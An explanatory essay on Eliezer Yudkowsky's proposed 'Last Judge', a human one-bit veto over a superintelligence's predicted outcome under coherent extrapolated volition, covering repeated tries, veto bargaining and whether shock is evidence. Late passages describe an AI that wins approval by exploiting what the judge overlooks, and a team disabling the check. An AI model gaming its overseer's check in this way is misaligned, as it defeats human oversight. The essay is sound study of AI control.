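# The Last Judge: a human veto over coherent extrapolated volition

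## What is being judged, and why anyone proposed to check it

The Last Judge is a safeguard that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky raised for the launch of a superintelligence, a machine far better than people at reasoning and planning. Before the machine begins to act on the world, one person looks at a prediction of the future it will bring about and either approves or vetoes the launch. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), an essay for the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), covers the idea in only a few paragraphs. Most of the essay is about what such a machine should do. Yudkowsky proposes that it carry out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought better. The machine would calculate this volition, and the judge would approve or reject the outcome.

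### Extrapolated volition and distance

Suppose Fred must choose between two boxes, A and B, exactly one of which holds a diamond. He guesses A and asks for it, but the diamond is in B. Yudkowsky claims that a bystander who knows this and hands Fred box A has done what Fred said but has not helped him. Fred asked for A only because he guessed it held the diamond, and he would have picked B had he known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B even while he asks for A.

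People often work out each other's volitions without having a name for it. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later page on the explanatory website Arbital, Yudkowsky describes a friend who asks you for orange juice from a refrigerator that turns out to hold only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because you imagine what your friend would ask for if they had seen inside the refrigerator.

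The 2004 essay gives a harder case than missing facts. Fred has decided to kill Steve, saying that Steve hurts people and someone must stop him. Examining Fred's mind shows that his real motive is hatred. He also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to outgrow hatred altogether. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's volition, because the man Fred hopes to become would be horrified by it. A person's extrapolated volition is what that person would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more the person they wish to be.

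In the diamond and lemonade examples, a friend can do the extrapolating in his head. An AI needs a procedure, which Yudkowsky calls a dynamic. It takes in what the AI knows about Fred, up to a complete readout of his brain, along with whatever else the AI knows, and it outputs an interpretation of what Fred would want. In between it does "something complicated", for which the essay offers no algorithm. Yudkowsky warns that the name guarantees nothing, since someone could call a process a "volition-extrapolating dynamic" even if it imagined a potted plant in Fred's place and decoded the waving of its leaves. Much of the case for an outside check rests on this warning.

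The more the imagined Fred differs from the real one, the harder it is for the real one to check the result. Yudkowsky makes Fred a hunter-gatherer whose people have never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks him what the code of a safe superintelligence should look like. Fred has wishes that bear on the answer. He would not want a machine to fill the solar system with paperclips, even though he does not know what a paperclip is. But a Fred who could write the code would have had years of teaching and dropped many of his people's beliefs, and today's Fred might not recognise him.

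Yudkowsky calls this gap "distance", meaning how difficult it would be to explain a volition to the person's present self. At short distance, as with the diamond, Fred agrees as soon as someone explains. At medium distance, he would need extended education and argument, after which the conclusion would look obvious in hindsight. Yudkowsky puts Fred's change of heart about Steve here. At long distance, the present self cannot understand the volition at all, which is different from finding it outrageous.

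Yudkowsky thinks a person helping someone else should extrapolate that person's wishes only as far as they would readily agree, because people extrapolate badly and are strongly inclined to run each other's lives. If the person being helped has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that. Yudkowsky makes an exception for superhuman helpers, since a genie that grants every ill-informed wish to the letter can kill the wisher. The proposal therefore lets a machine extrapolate further than any human helper should be trusted to. The further it extrapolates, the less an ordinary person has to go on when judging the result.

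### CEV and the initial dynamic

Coherent extrapolated volition extends this idea to humanity. It consists of the wishes on which people's extrapolated volitions agree strongly enough for the AI to act on them. Agreement depends on how strong and clear preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a minor, confused preference of 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one of 10 percent. The extrapolation also has to cover how people would influence one another, since nobody grows up in isolation. On the Arbital page, Yudkowsky expects that nearly everyone's extrapolated volition would oppose a future in which a machine turns people into paperclips, but that opinions on pizza toppings would still differ. The AI should therefore prevent that future and not interfere with people's choice of toppings.

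The programmers write an initial dynamic, the first procedure for working out humanity's extrapolated volition. They do not have to get it exactly right, because it may later replace itself. Yudkowsky hopes to give it a request as broad as "Write a piece of code that humanity wants to run." The result might be a better way of extrapolating, a constitution, or something that is not an AI at all.

Yudkowsky sees limits to this. The initial dynamic must work well enough to answer extremely complex questions, because one "cannot bootstrap from a vacuum". Different satisfactory starting points might also lead to different end states, each the best by its own standard. He accepts that possibility ("okay. Whatever.") as long as the end state is a good place to live, and somebody would have to check that it is. A Last Judge would be reviewing the end state of a series of rewrites that began with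 a procedure the programmers knew to be imperfect, rather than a policy they had written down.

### Design error and technical failure

Much of the essay concerns technical failure, another kind of disaster, in which the goal the builders had in mind never makes it into the machine. An AI that learns from pictures of smiling people may go on to cover the solar system with tiny molecular smiley faces. An AI that values presses of a reward button may fill the solar system with ever larger numbers that stand for reward. The stock example is a solar system filled with paperclips. A better moral philosophy would not prevent these results. Yudkowsky wrote of careless builders, "Mostly, they're just gonna kill ya," and expected most of them to meet technical failure long before any subtler trouble.

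A design error can do its damage only once the builders can make a machine pursue what they specify, because the machine then pursues a bad specification. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect human life and prevent all pain and distress, but take away liberty and most other things that people love. CEV is an attempt to avoid this by leaving the moral content to humanity, though it is still a specification that somebody has to write. Section 4.2 of the essay therefore discusses an initial dynamic that "works as designed, but not as planned" and harms people instead of helping them.

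Thomas Cederborg, who has criticised both CEV and the Last Judge in a series of online posts, draws the same distinction with a deliberately absurd example. In the discussion under *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, he imagines Bill, a well-meaning designer who believes he should build an AI that maximises suffering. If Bill's AI fills space with little pictures of sad faces, Bill has failed, and better engineering would fix the problem. If it maximises actual suffering, Bill has succeeded, and better engineering would only have helped him succeed sooner. The only useful thing anyone can do for Bill is show him that his aim is bad. That is easy with suffering, but Cederborg is concerned with aims whose badness is much harder to see, and he counts a version of CEV among them.

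The line is less sharp for CEV than for Bill. Yudkowsky, on Arbital, imagines ancient Greeks who build a CEV mechanism, virtuously decline to look at its output, and end up with a world of paperclips because the mechanism does something unforeseen when a superintelligence runs it. One could say that they failed to build what they specified, or that they built it but had specified the wrong thing. In either case, anyone who had looked at an accurate prediction would have seen paperclips. One attraction of checking the outcome as well as the code is that the check can reveal a failure before anyone has correctly diagnosed it.

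### The exit inside CEV and its blind spot

CEV already contains a check of its own. Extrapolated people have views on whether an AI should carry out their extrapolated volitions at all. If they would rather it did not, the system replaces itself with something they do want, or shuts down in an orderly way. The AI also uses its greater intelligence to search for horrors that people would come to regret, so that "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now." Yudkowsky complains that other proposals for machine morality, which he lumps together as Four Great Moral Principles, have no such emergency exit if the four principles turn out to be the wrong ones.

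The attempt can also stop if humanity's wishes prove too chaotic to extrapolate. In that case, a young system should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or suspend itself, or shut down, rather than guess. If the AI finds that it cannot predict human moral judgments, the attempt ends early and harmlessly.

All of these exits depend on an extrapolation that is at least roughly right. The AI computes what Fred would want if he knew more and thought longer, then checks whether this computed Fred would object to the plan. If the computation is sound, he will reject a plan that would appal a wiser Fred. An unsound computation produces some other mind, whose consent is no evidence of what Fred would want. The AI may not detect the error, because the computed wishes may still agree with one another and the predictions may still be confident. In that case, the AI takes none of the exits.

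A more intelligent AI would not obviously be better at catching a wrong extrapolation procedure. In *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, Cederborg argues that nobody can rely on an AI to notice this mistake, just as nobody can rely on it to notice that it has the wrong goal, because the procedure defines the goal. There are many ways to map a person onto an idealised mind, and in his view none is objectively correct, so a more intelligent AI would have no further fact to discover. It would fully understand its makers' mistake but have no reason to correct it.

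This argument against CEV's internal check is probably a little too strong. A slightly wrong extrapolation of Fred may still be enough like him to see that something is off and want a better procedure, and Yudkowsky's plan for an initial dynamic that replaces itself assumes that many errors can be corrected this way. Cederborg would reply that changing one detail of the procedure can change the outcome completely. Neither of them has a way to tell in advance which errors will correct themselves. If an extrapolation has gone wrong and the minds it produces approve of it, the internal check won't catch the error, and somebody has to consult a mind that the procedure did not produce.

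### The Last Judge in section 4.2

Yudkowsky does not spell out that argument in 2004. He reaches the Last Judge through a more general rule of caution, that no procedure, piece of information or moral principle should be trusted "until you see that it works better than you do." Parts that work separately may still fail when combined. An AI should take over checking itself only after its makers have verified that it does this significantly better than they do.

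Under that rule, Yudkowsky suggested, maybe the programmers should peek at the extrapolated outcome before they set the machine irrevocably in motion. But he immediately asked whether the past should have a veto over the future. He also described a variant in which the programmers appoint a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who looks at the outcome and returns one bit, 1 or 0. He didn't commit to any of these ideas, and wrote that neither having someone look nor going ahead with nobody looking was a trivial matter. He expected the theory of safe AI, which he was still developing, to determine what verification would suffice and whether it had to include a Last Judge. He warned that the judge would be hard to set up safely, and wrote that the problem deserved its own essay, which he might not have time to write.

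Elsewhere in the same document, Yudkowsky relies more on the judge to reassure readers, though he would not promise to install one. One correspondent worries that a majority of extrapolated humanity could override what he regards as an inalienable right. Yudkowsky concedes that the initial dynamic does not rule this out, and argues that adding a bill of rights would amount to taking over the world. The remaining safeguard is "Last Judge, or whatever FAI theory dictates for verification" (FAI is his abbreviation for Friendly AI). In another answer he allows the programmers to try more than one definition of what humanity wants, on several conditions, including that a Last Judge looks at the actual answer and checks that it makes sense.

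### Chronology

The essay describes Yudkowsky's views as of May 2004. Within days he declared parts of it obsolete in the text itself, and he said he might scrap CEV entirely in 2005. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed CEV in a chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The same chapter has a section on what he calls ratification, a human review of the AI's plans before it acts on them.

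By the time of the Arbital page, Yudkowsky had postponed CEV. He calls it far too challenging for any project's first attempt at machine intelligence, but something a team might agree on for its second AI, after a more limited one has removed the immediate danger. The page still includes the single human with a yes-or-no verdict as "one possible approach". In a note added in 2023, he credits Cederborg with spotting that one way of settling disagreements within CEV, a bargaining scheme based on Bostrom's idea of a parliament, gives disproportionate power to people who want to harm others.

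Cederborg described that flaw in his post on CEV. He discussed the Last Judge in a later post, which is mostly about a modified form of the safeguard. In this form, the veto goes to an extrapolated judge, an idealised version of a person that the AI itself computes.

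## Why the judge may stop the system but not steer it

The living judge of the original proposal makes one decision, at a point when the machine has worked out what it would do but has not yet done any of it. Yudkowsky never lists the steps, but his essay and the later Arbital page together imply an order:

1. The programmers finish the initial dynamic and run it, so that the AI begins to work out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition.
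2. The AI predicts the outcome of acting on that volition, but does not yet act.
3. The judge looks at the preview, a report of the predicted outcome.
4. The judge returns one bit: 1 to proceed or 0 to stop.
5. After a 1, the programmers launch the AI and keep no special control over it. After a 0, they shut it down.

The judge's veto works only if the AI can calculate without affecting the world. If a machine that can model billions of minds starts changing the world while it is still computing, the veto comes too late. Yudkowsky does not explain how to prevent this.

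He does state that the launch has to be final. At some point someone makes the last decision, and from then on the programmers have no more say than anyone else. He doesn't spell out why, but one possible reason is that anyone who could still shut down the AI years later could threaten to do so, and everyone who depended on it would have to humour them. Because the launch is final, nobody can undo a wrongful approval, which lets through a system whose outcome will be bad, even if the judge notices the problem a week later.

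### Off switches and steering wheels

Yudkowsky writes that "steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," and he gives a moral reason for the distinction. In his view, programmers who adjust a running CEV to suit themselves are taking over the world, even if they mean well. But they have no obligation to launch something they want no part of. A person may always decline to act or stop work already begun, and the programmers can exercise that right by dissolving the AI, voting on whether to dissolve it, or leaving the decision to a Last Judge. He argues that a veto before launch leaves humanity "no worse off than before."

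Yudkowsky tests such rules by imagining that people he fears have to follow them. Suppose the first team able to build a safe superintelligence belongs to al-Qaeda, and its members are cautious enough to worry about their own mistakes. He asks what advice he would give them, then tries to follow it himself. If they could steer the system, they would write their version of Islam into everyone's future, but if they could only stop it, the worst they could do with that power is leave the world without their machine. He is uneasy about giving them even the power to stop it, and would want many safeguards around their judge, who might be tempted to meddle after discovering that everyone ends up an atheist.

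The same ban covers small, well-meant corrections. If the programmers fix one feature of the future in advance, they make that decision in humanity's place. Yudkowsky also doubts that he would choose well. He expects that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong.

CEV originally had a similar asymmetry between forbidding and requiring. Yudkowsky imagines that our remote future selves will very probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can follow. He doesn't think an AI should therefore press cheesecake on people today, but he does think it should probably stop them from destroying existing cheesecake. Letting an adviser forbid things is safer than letting them give orders, especially when the adviser is hard to understand. Yudkowsky came to doubt that these exact rules belonged in the initial dynamic, but the reasoning also applies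 to the judge, because a person from the present knows very little about a transformed world and needs much less knowledge to stop it than to redesign it.

The claim that a veto leaves humanity no worse off has a weak point. Stopping the AI leaves humanity exposed to the careless builders whom Yudkowsky expected to kill everyone. A wrongful veto, which stops a system whose outcome would have been good, could therefore do as much harm as any mistake a person has ever made. A veto is safer than the power to steer in a narrower sense, because a judge who wants a particular future can't get it by saying no, provided that the no is final.

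### The two kinds of Greeks

The judge also has to look at the outcome, which is itself risky. The Arbital page treats this as a trade-off between safety and moral hazard, meaning the temptation for those who see the outcome to replace humanity's wishes with their own.

Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with ancient Greeks who invent superintelligence. They would have programmed in glorious death in combat as a goal. Suppose they are wise enough to build a CEV mechanism instead, but look at its output before switching it on and are horrified to see a future in which nobody dies gloriously in battle. If they override the result, they have wasted the effort of building CEV, which was meant to keep them from imposing their values on everyone who came after them. Greeks who refuse to look avoid that temptation but end up with a world turned into paperclips.

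People look at an outcome for two reasons, and these need different amounts of information. Someone who wants to improve the system needs to know what went wrong, in as much detail as possible. Someone who only wants to know whether it went horribly wrong needs a yes or a no. Detailed feedback makes the better debugging tool, but the Greeks could use the same feedback to put the battles back in. Arbital's suggested compromise is the single judge's one-bit verdict, with no other information reaching the programmers after a 0. (The page imagines the judge in a room rigged with explosives, an arrangement that raises problems of its own.)

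The compromise doesn't remove the judge's own moral hazard. A Greek judge could still reject a future because it is peaceful, but he would get no battles in exchange, so he has less to gain by doing so. The programmers also learn very little from a veto. They receive the same 0 whether the judge saw paperclips or a world without war, so they can't tell whether he prevented a disaster or blocked a good future.

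### What happens after a no

Yudkowsky wanted the programmers to keep trying after a veto. He lists several things they might extrapolate instead of actual humanity: an idealised generic human, the same human with an initial push towards altruism or "transpersonal philosophy", or an imaginary civilisation of genetically diverse people drawn from the nicest 1 percent or so.

Yudkowsky warns against flipping through acceptable solutions in search of one that suits you especially well, which he calls gerrymandering. He would allow the programmers "at least three tries", partly because three is the traditional number of wishes, and counts this as 1.6 bits of influence over the future. He would be extremely reluctant to let them flip through sixteen.

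The count uses base-2 logarithms, which give the number of yes-or-no questions needed to pick out one of several equal alternatives. Choosing freely among three designs takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits, and choosing among sixteen takes log₂ 16 = 4. A team with only one design has log₂ 1 = 0 bits of influence over which AI it launches, because it can only choose whether to launch. Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Measuring Optimization Power* generalises the idea. Its measure is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability that a random selection would produce an outcome at least as good, by the chooser's own preferences, as the one the chooser got. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of someone who achieves the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the person has exerted log₂(8/2) = 2 bits of optimisation.

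Four bits of control over the future may be enough to settle the questions a judge cares about most. Suppose a future can either keep or abolish private property, have or lack religion, upload everyone into computers or leave them in their bodies, and permit or forbid war. There are sixteen combinations. A judge who knew the programmers would work through all of them could reject each one until a favourite came up, and so decide all four questions without expressing an opinion on any of them.

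The measure also leaves out the programmers' choice of which options to put on the list. With a list of three, the figure of 1.6 bits covers only the judge's choice among them, though the programmers picked those three from an enormous number of possibilities. Their decision whether the next attempt extrapolates a generic altruist or an imaginary civilisation of nice people may change the future more than the judge's verdict does.

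Yudkowsky would let the programmers try several definitions of what humanity wants, but under conditions that limit their influence. Besides the Last Judge's check, he requires that the search test only for coherence, cover few options, accept the first satisfactory result rather than seek the best, and never force agreement where there is none. His example varies only how far to extrapolate and which of two orders the calculations follow. If changing these doesn't work, the attempt fails. The programmers cannot easily gerrymander the result this way, because their opinion of the resulting future plays no part in the search. A search that restarted whenever a judge disliked the future would lack this protection.

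### Holding out for a better offer

So far the judge has been honest, rejecting only futures that seem unacceptable. But a judge who expects another design after a rejection has a reason to reject an acceptable one in the hope of a better one. Economists have studied this problem in politics, where presidents veto bills and wait for the legislature to send better ones. In *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2022) analyse a game between a proposer, who makes offers without knowing exactly what the vetoer wants, and the vetoer, who can only accept or reject them. If she rejects an offer, the status quo continues until she accepts a later one.

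Suppose the possible policies lie on a line, with the status quo at 0 and the proposer's favourite at 1. The vetoer's favourite is 0.4, and she dislikes policies in proportion to their distance from it. She will accept anything between 0 and 0.8, since nothing in that range is worse for her than the status quo. If the proposer knows this and can make only one offer, he offers 0.8. That leaves her exactly as well off as under the status quo, so her veto protects her from worse outcomes but gains her nothing. Yudkowsky wants something similar from a Last Judge, who should be able to block a disaster but not shape the future to their own preferences.

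When offers are repeated, the vetoer may reject a policy she prefers to the status quo because she expects a better one to follow. Ali and colleagues find that when both sides are patient, the proposer can start with demanding offers and quickly give way. In that case the vetoer ends up with roughly her favourite policy, unless that policy is extreme, so her power to refuse becomes close to a power to steer.

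Their main result is that this need not happen. The proposer can start with a modest offer that only a vetoer with modest tastes would accept. If she turns it down, he concludes that her favourite policy is closer to his own, and he can then credibly refuse to offer anything but what he wants. Under certain conditions he does about as well as if he could commit to a strategy in advance. Which pattern prevails depends partly on what the two sides expect of each other, so the rules and the vetoer's patience alone don't determine it.

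The analogy to the judge is imperfect in a worrying way, because the proposer in the game fights for a favourite policy, while CEV's programmers are supposed to have no favourite future. If they only want a yes, they have no reason to resist a judge who holds out for a better offer. A strict limit on tries helps, because a judge who knows the offers will run out has less to gain by waiting. Ali and colleagues make the same point about bargaining, where a short horizon gives the proposer much of the power he would have if he could commit himself.

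A more elaborate scheme on Arbital addresses the problem directly. It gives the veto to an idealised version of the project's contributors, who may vote up or down but not make detailed corrections. If they reject both the main plan and one fallback, the AI shuts down. The extrapolation also removes any thought that the fallback might be preferable, so the contributors judge only whether the plan is too horrible to allow. Programmers cannot remove that thought from a living judge. They could conceal how many designs remain, or bring in a new judge each time, but any judge who has read Yudkowsky's essay would know that three tries is the usual number.

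### Hidden flaws

Repeated tries are dangerous even when nobody is rejecting designs to get a preferred outcome. A note on the Arbital page warns against a project that takes a dozen tries at defining CEV, because the version that finally passed would probably be "the first answer all of whose remaining flaws were hidden." The note is about definitions that fail because people's volitions do not cohere, but the same reasoning applies to designs that a judge rejects. Each rejection removes a design with visible flaws, but a bad design whose flaws the judge can't see can still pass.

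Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that 20 percent of a team's designs are good. The judge passes 90 percent of the good designs and 10 percent of the bad ones, and each new design is independent of the last. On one try, the team has an 18 percent chance (0.2 × 0.9) of launching a good design and an 8 percent chance (0.8 × 0.1) of launching a bad one. The other 74 percent of the time, the judge says no and the team tries again if allowed.

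| Tries allowed | Launches a good design | Launches a bad design | Never launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 8% | 74% |
| 3 | 41% | 18% | 41% |
| 16 | 69% | 31% | 1% |
| No limit | 69% | 31% | 0% |

The judge catches nine bad designs in ten, but a team that keeps trying will still launch a bad one almost a third of the time. This is because most of the designs are bad, and each new attempt is another chance for the judge to miss one.

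Yet the table does not justify a limit of three. In it, the odds that an approved launch will be good are 18 to 8, whether approval comes on the first try or the fiftieth. If a bad launch would do more than 2.25 times as much harm as a good launch would do good, compared with launching nothing, the team shouldn't try even once. If it would do less, the team should keep trying for as long as it can. Yudkowsky leans towards continuing when the alternative is that humanity perishes. Cederborg, who thinks a well-built AI with a bad aim could produce something far worse than extinction, has reason not to try at all.

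Limiting the number of tries makes sense if a veto counts as evidence about the team, and Yudkowsky thinks it should. He writes that if the first try fails, the programmers demanded too little of themselves and must rethink their whole strategy, and that anyone who needs more than three tries is incompetent, even if they save the human species.

To include this in the example, suppose the team is equally likely to be capable, with 40 percent of its designs good, or hopeless, with none good. Overall, 20 percent of its first designs are still good. But the judge vetoes a capable team's design 58 percent of the time and a hopeless team's 90 percent of the time, so every veto makes it more likely that the team is hopeless. If the judge approves the first design, it is good with probability 69 percent. That probability falls to 54 percent for a design approved on the third try and 45 percent on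 the fourth, when an approval is more likely to be wrong than right. On the sixteenth try it is about half of 1 percent. Different assumptions would change how soon an approval stops being much evidence that a design is good, and the arithmetic gives no particular reason to set the limit at three. A run of vetoes could also mean that the judge is at fault, and in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* Cederborg worries that a team in a race might conclude this too readily and disable the check.

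### Designs that learn from the verdict

Real programmers would revise the last design, hoping the judge would approve it, rather than draw a new one at random. The result would then depend on what their changes accomplish.

If the designers find the actual mistake after each veto, more tries help. Suppose the judge still passes 90 percent of good designs and 10 percent of bad ones, and the share of good designs rises from 20 percent on the first try to 40 percent on the second and 60 percent on the third. Three tries then launch a good design 68 percent of the time and a bad one 14 percent. Now suppose the changes only remove whatever the judge was likely to notice. The share of good designs stays at 20 percent, but the judge passes 10 percent of bad designs on the first try, 20 percent on the second and 40 percent on the third. Three tries then launch a good design 40 percent of the time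 and a bad one 35 percent, so a design the judge approves is good only about 53 percent of the time.

Both teams could see the same verdicts, two noes followed by a yes. To know which case they were in, they would have to understand why the earlier designs failed, and a one-bit verdict doesn't show that. A longer report from the judge would make it easier to repair a real mistake, but it would also make it easier to hide one and would give the judge a way to ask for a particular future. The danger grows if the programmers ask the AI to redesign the system. An AI that searches for a design the judge will approve could find one by improving the future or by exploiting what the judge overlooks, and nothing in the request favours improving the future.

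## Telling a bad future from a strange one

The figures so far assume a judge who approves nine in ten good designs. Yudkowsky gave a reason to doubt that anyone could do so well. People from the past would recoil from the present, including the parts that are better than what they had, and he expected people today to recoil from a good future in the same way.

### America in 1800

Yudkowsky tests whether the past should have a veto over the future by imagining Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad to learn that slavery had ended. Others, who thought the whites of each state should vote on whether black people were persons, would see a federal government imposing a few whites' opinion on every state. He thinks even most abolitionists would have found interracial marriage disgusting, and might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led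 to that.

Yudkowsky concludes that something about the future after superintelligence is guaranteed to horrify us, "no matter how good things get." His examples include a world without private property, one that uploads everyone into computers whether they like it or not, and one where rape is legal. Some of these are easier than others to explain as culture shock. A wiser society might well do without private property, but legal rape sounds like an atrocity unless life has changed so much that the words describe something else. Yudkowsky doesn't say what he has in mind for this example.

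The reaction in 1800 would also have depended on who was asked. Yudkowsky considers abolitionists and their opponents, but not enslaved Americans, who might have found much of the year 2000 bewildering but would hardly have vetoed it.

In *Eutopia is Scary* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin to the present. Franklin was probably forward-looking enough to agree that life had improved, but Yudkowsky expects the visit would still disgust and frighten him. Yudkowsky then tried to invent a better world that he himself would find offensive. In it, talking about science in public was taboo, for the same reason that people don't give away the ending of a movie. After a while, he began to think that getting rid of textbooks might really be a good idea.

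So shock can wear off with familiarity, at least for one man in a world he invented. But he also wrote that it was so seductive that he had to make a serious effort to resist it. A judge who grows used to a future may have come to understand it better, or may have stopped noticing what was wrong with it.

### What shock is worth as evidence

An observation is evidence that a future is bad only if bad futures are more likely than good ones to produce it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge initially thinks a future is equally likely to be good or bad, and that 95 percent of good futures and 99 percent of bad ones would shock the judge. Out of 100 good futures and 100 bad ones, 95 good and 99 bad would cause shock. A shocked judge should therefore think the future is bad with probability 99/194, or about 51 percent, which is only one point higher than before, however intense the shock.

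Calm would be better evidence. Only five of the good futures and one of the bad ones leave the judge calm, so a calm judge should be 83 percent confident that the future is good. But that happens in only 6 of the 200 cases, and a judge who approved only those futures would veto 95 of the 100 good ones. The futures that passed would probably also be the ones that differ least from today's world. Cold Takes' *Visualizing Utopia* describes a spectrum of imagined utopias, from today's world with a few contained improvements to worlds that don't resemble it at all, and the radical end sounds both more perfect and more frightening.

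Taken literally, Yudkowsky's word "guaranteed" means that every good future is shocking. A future that isn't shocking must then be bad, and shock is very slight evidence that a future is good. He rejects that sort of reasoning in *Eutopia is Scary*, where he calls "I shock you therefore I'm right" one of the most annoying non-sequiturs. He writes that most possible changes lead towards disorder, and that only a very few discomforts come from things getting better.

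His point about disorder concerns the odds that a future is bad before anyone looks at it, and a judge who gives shock little weight is left with roughly those odds. If 80 percent of a team's designs are bad, a shocked judge should still think this one has an 81 percent chance of being bad, and shouldn't approve it just because horror is weak evidence.

### Are later values wiser or only different?

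The example of 1800 is persuasive because most readers think that America's values have improved since then. Yudkowsky similarly wrote that humanity's moral ideas had improved greatly over the last few thousand years. If that trend continues, the judge's horror at the future will often be mistaken, as the horror of Americans in 1800 would have been.

In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel lays out the cases for and against moral progress. Cultures once celebrated aggressive war, as the many children named after Alexander the Great suggest, and most now condemn it. Condemnation of slavery and mass killing is also more widespread, and more cultures recognise the rights of women, workers and children. An optimist can explain these changes by education, contact between cultures, and a long record of argument in which people test ideas and build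 on them. A sceptic will answer that anyone who holds today's values will naturally find them better than earlier ones.

Yudkowsky has a character named Subhan make the sceptic's point in a dialogue, and he returns to it in *Whither Moral Progress?* (2008). If people measure progress by closeness to their own views, a random walk will look like steady improvement, because it ends where they stand. Yudkowsky compares this to someone who charts the difference between past and present, sees it shrinking, and predicts that the future will be even more like the present than the present is. He can easily imagine a later civilisation condemning his own for its treatment of chimpanzees, but he admits that this does not prove that moral progress exists.

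Schwitzgebel proposes a way to test the two views. His example has 26 values, each of which a culture can hold at any strength from −1 to +1. If history tends towards moral truth, cultures that start far from the right settings should move towards them, and cultures already near them should tend to stay or return. If values wander at random, no setting should be hard to leave, and trends should run in both directions. Nobody yet has the data, which would have to cover many cultures over centuries or millennia. Even a clear trend would not show whether morality or something else, such as economic advantage, was driving it. *Narrowing Circle*, an essay on gwern.net, also warns that leaving out counter-examples can create the appearance of progress.

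Still, there are reasons to expect moral change to have some direction. In *[SEQ RERUN] Whither Moral Progress?*, a later discussion of Yudkowsky's post, one contributor argues that people want their morality to be consistent. As they get better at abstract reasoning, they notice when they treat similar cases differently, and must either change one judgment or find a relevant difference. Their ancestors would have accepted the demand for consistency, though not necessarily everything that followed from it.

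This dispute affects how strongly the judge's horror counts as evidence that a future is bad. On the optimist's view, the Americans of 1800 were wrong to be horrified. If values only drift, with no tendency to improve, their horror was not a mistake, and a judge who recoils from a future has correctly noticed that its people don't share the judge's values. A judge who takes "bad" to mean "far from what I value" could then treat horror as fairly good evidence of a bad future.

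On Arbital's account of CEV, "not every change is an improvement," and a change in values counts as progress if it would come from learning facts, weighing more arguments or understanding oneself better. By that standard, a judge should ask why people in the preview came to think as they do. A judge might accept values that people reached by discovering that their ancestors were wrong about someone's capacity to suffer, and distrust values that spread because their holders won a war.

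Rapid change can also produce horror by itself. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out in a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, a paper about the arrival of superintelligence, that when change accelerates and lifespans don't shrink, people see values change more within one lifetime. Older generations then dislike the values of younger and more powerful ones. A Last Judge may be looking at more change than any generation has lived through, and would probably feel some of this dislike even if every change were for the better.

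### Signs more reliable than horror

Some features are much more common in bad futures than in good ones. The clearest is extinction, and a judge could easily recognise a solar system of paperclips as bad. But it is less clear what counts as extinction when humanity's successors are not human. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), Hanson argues that future AIs would be our descendants rather than competing aliens, and that natural selection favours caring about one's descendants even when they are very different. A judge could accept this and still object, because what natural selection favours may not be worth wanting. The judge would also need to know whether the successors have lives that matter, and whether people became them willingly. A future full of human figures could be as worthless as one full of paperclips if nobody in it is conscious.

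Suffering that nobody endorses is another strong sign of a bad future, but this test is too lenient if taken literally. Arbital's "selfish bastards" problem supposes that 90 percent of extrapolated humanity would choose a world where people may own and hurt artificial persons. That world would pass the test because many people in it endorse the suffering. A better test is whether the sufferers would accept it if they understood their situation and were free to refuse. Athletes and mourners might accept their suffering, but the artificial persons presumably would not. Even this test fails if the AI has altered the victims until they approve, or if the judge doesn't recognise them as persons.

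The judge can also ask whether the people in the preview can still change course. If they can, they may be able to correct a mistake that the judge missed. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) defend markets governed by democracies as the best way to navigate the far future. They argue that writers who think small errors could permanently lock in bad values underestimate the institutions that have helped liberal societies avoid crises predicted in the past. If they are right, a judge has reason to look for working institutions and to worry less about any one strange custom.

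However, permanent rules are not always a bad sign. Yudkowsky guesses that humanity's extrapolated volition might permanently write a bill of rights into the system, so that later generations could never allow certain horrors. A judge who treated all permanence as a loss of control would veto that protection. A society with no permanent rules can also change for the worse, perhaps a century after the preview ends.

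### The bereft parents

Yudkowsky offers a case that would be hard even for a judge who looked for all these signs. He uses it to explain why the first system should not simply give each individual what that individual's own volition calls for. A six-month-old infant doesn't have the idea of growing into a human adult. That idea is in its genes and its parents' minds. An AI that extrapolated the infant alone, and took the result literally, might help it grow into a powerful mind that never becomes human, and its parents would in effect have lost their child.

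Yudkowsky thinks this would be "following philosophy off a cliff." He also imagines a thirty-second-century civilisation replying that far stranger minds exist by then and asking who he is to judge the infant's choice. He then asks whether the reader would volunteer as Last Judge, look at the "weeping and bereft parents", read the sage moral philosophy justifying their loss, and decide whether this is a reason to shut down the AI.

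Nobody has died in this future. The infant doesn't suffer and got what it wanted. The parents do suffer and don't accept it, but a slaveholder in 1800 wouldn't have accepted losing his slaves either, and his grief didn't justify slavery. The cases differ if the infant has lost something, which is true only if its interests include those of the person it would have become. That is a moral question, so even a perfect prediction couldn't settle it. Yudkowsky says he doesn't expect this future, "in exact proportion to how much I don't want it to happen".

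The problem is worse because the judge can only approve or veto the future as a whole. The same future might have ended disease and war, and the judge cannot reject what happens to the infants without rejecting that too.

### Discounting horror too far

A judge who takes Yudkowsky's lesson too far may approve a bad future because they distrust their own disgust. For example, the judge might preview Arbital's slave-owning future, where citizens are prosperous and kind to one another, the law permits what they do to artificial people, and philosophers can explain why. The judge feels sick but approves it anyway, remembering how Americans of 1800 would have felt about interracial marriage.

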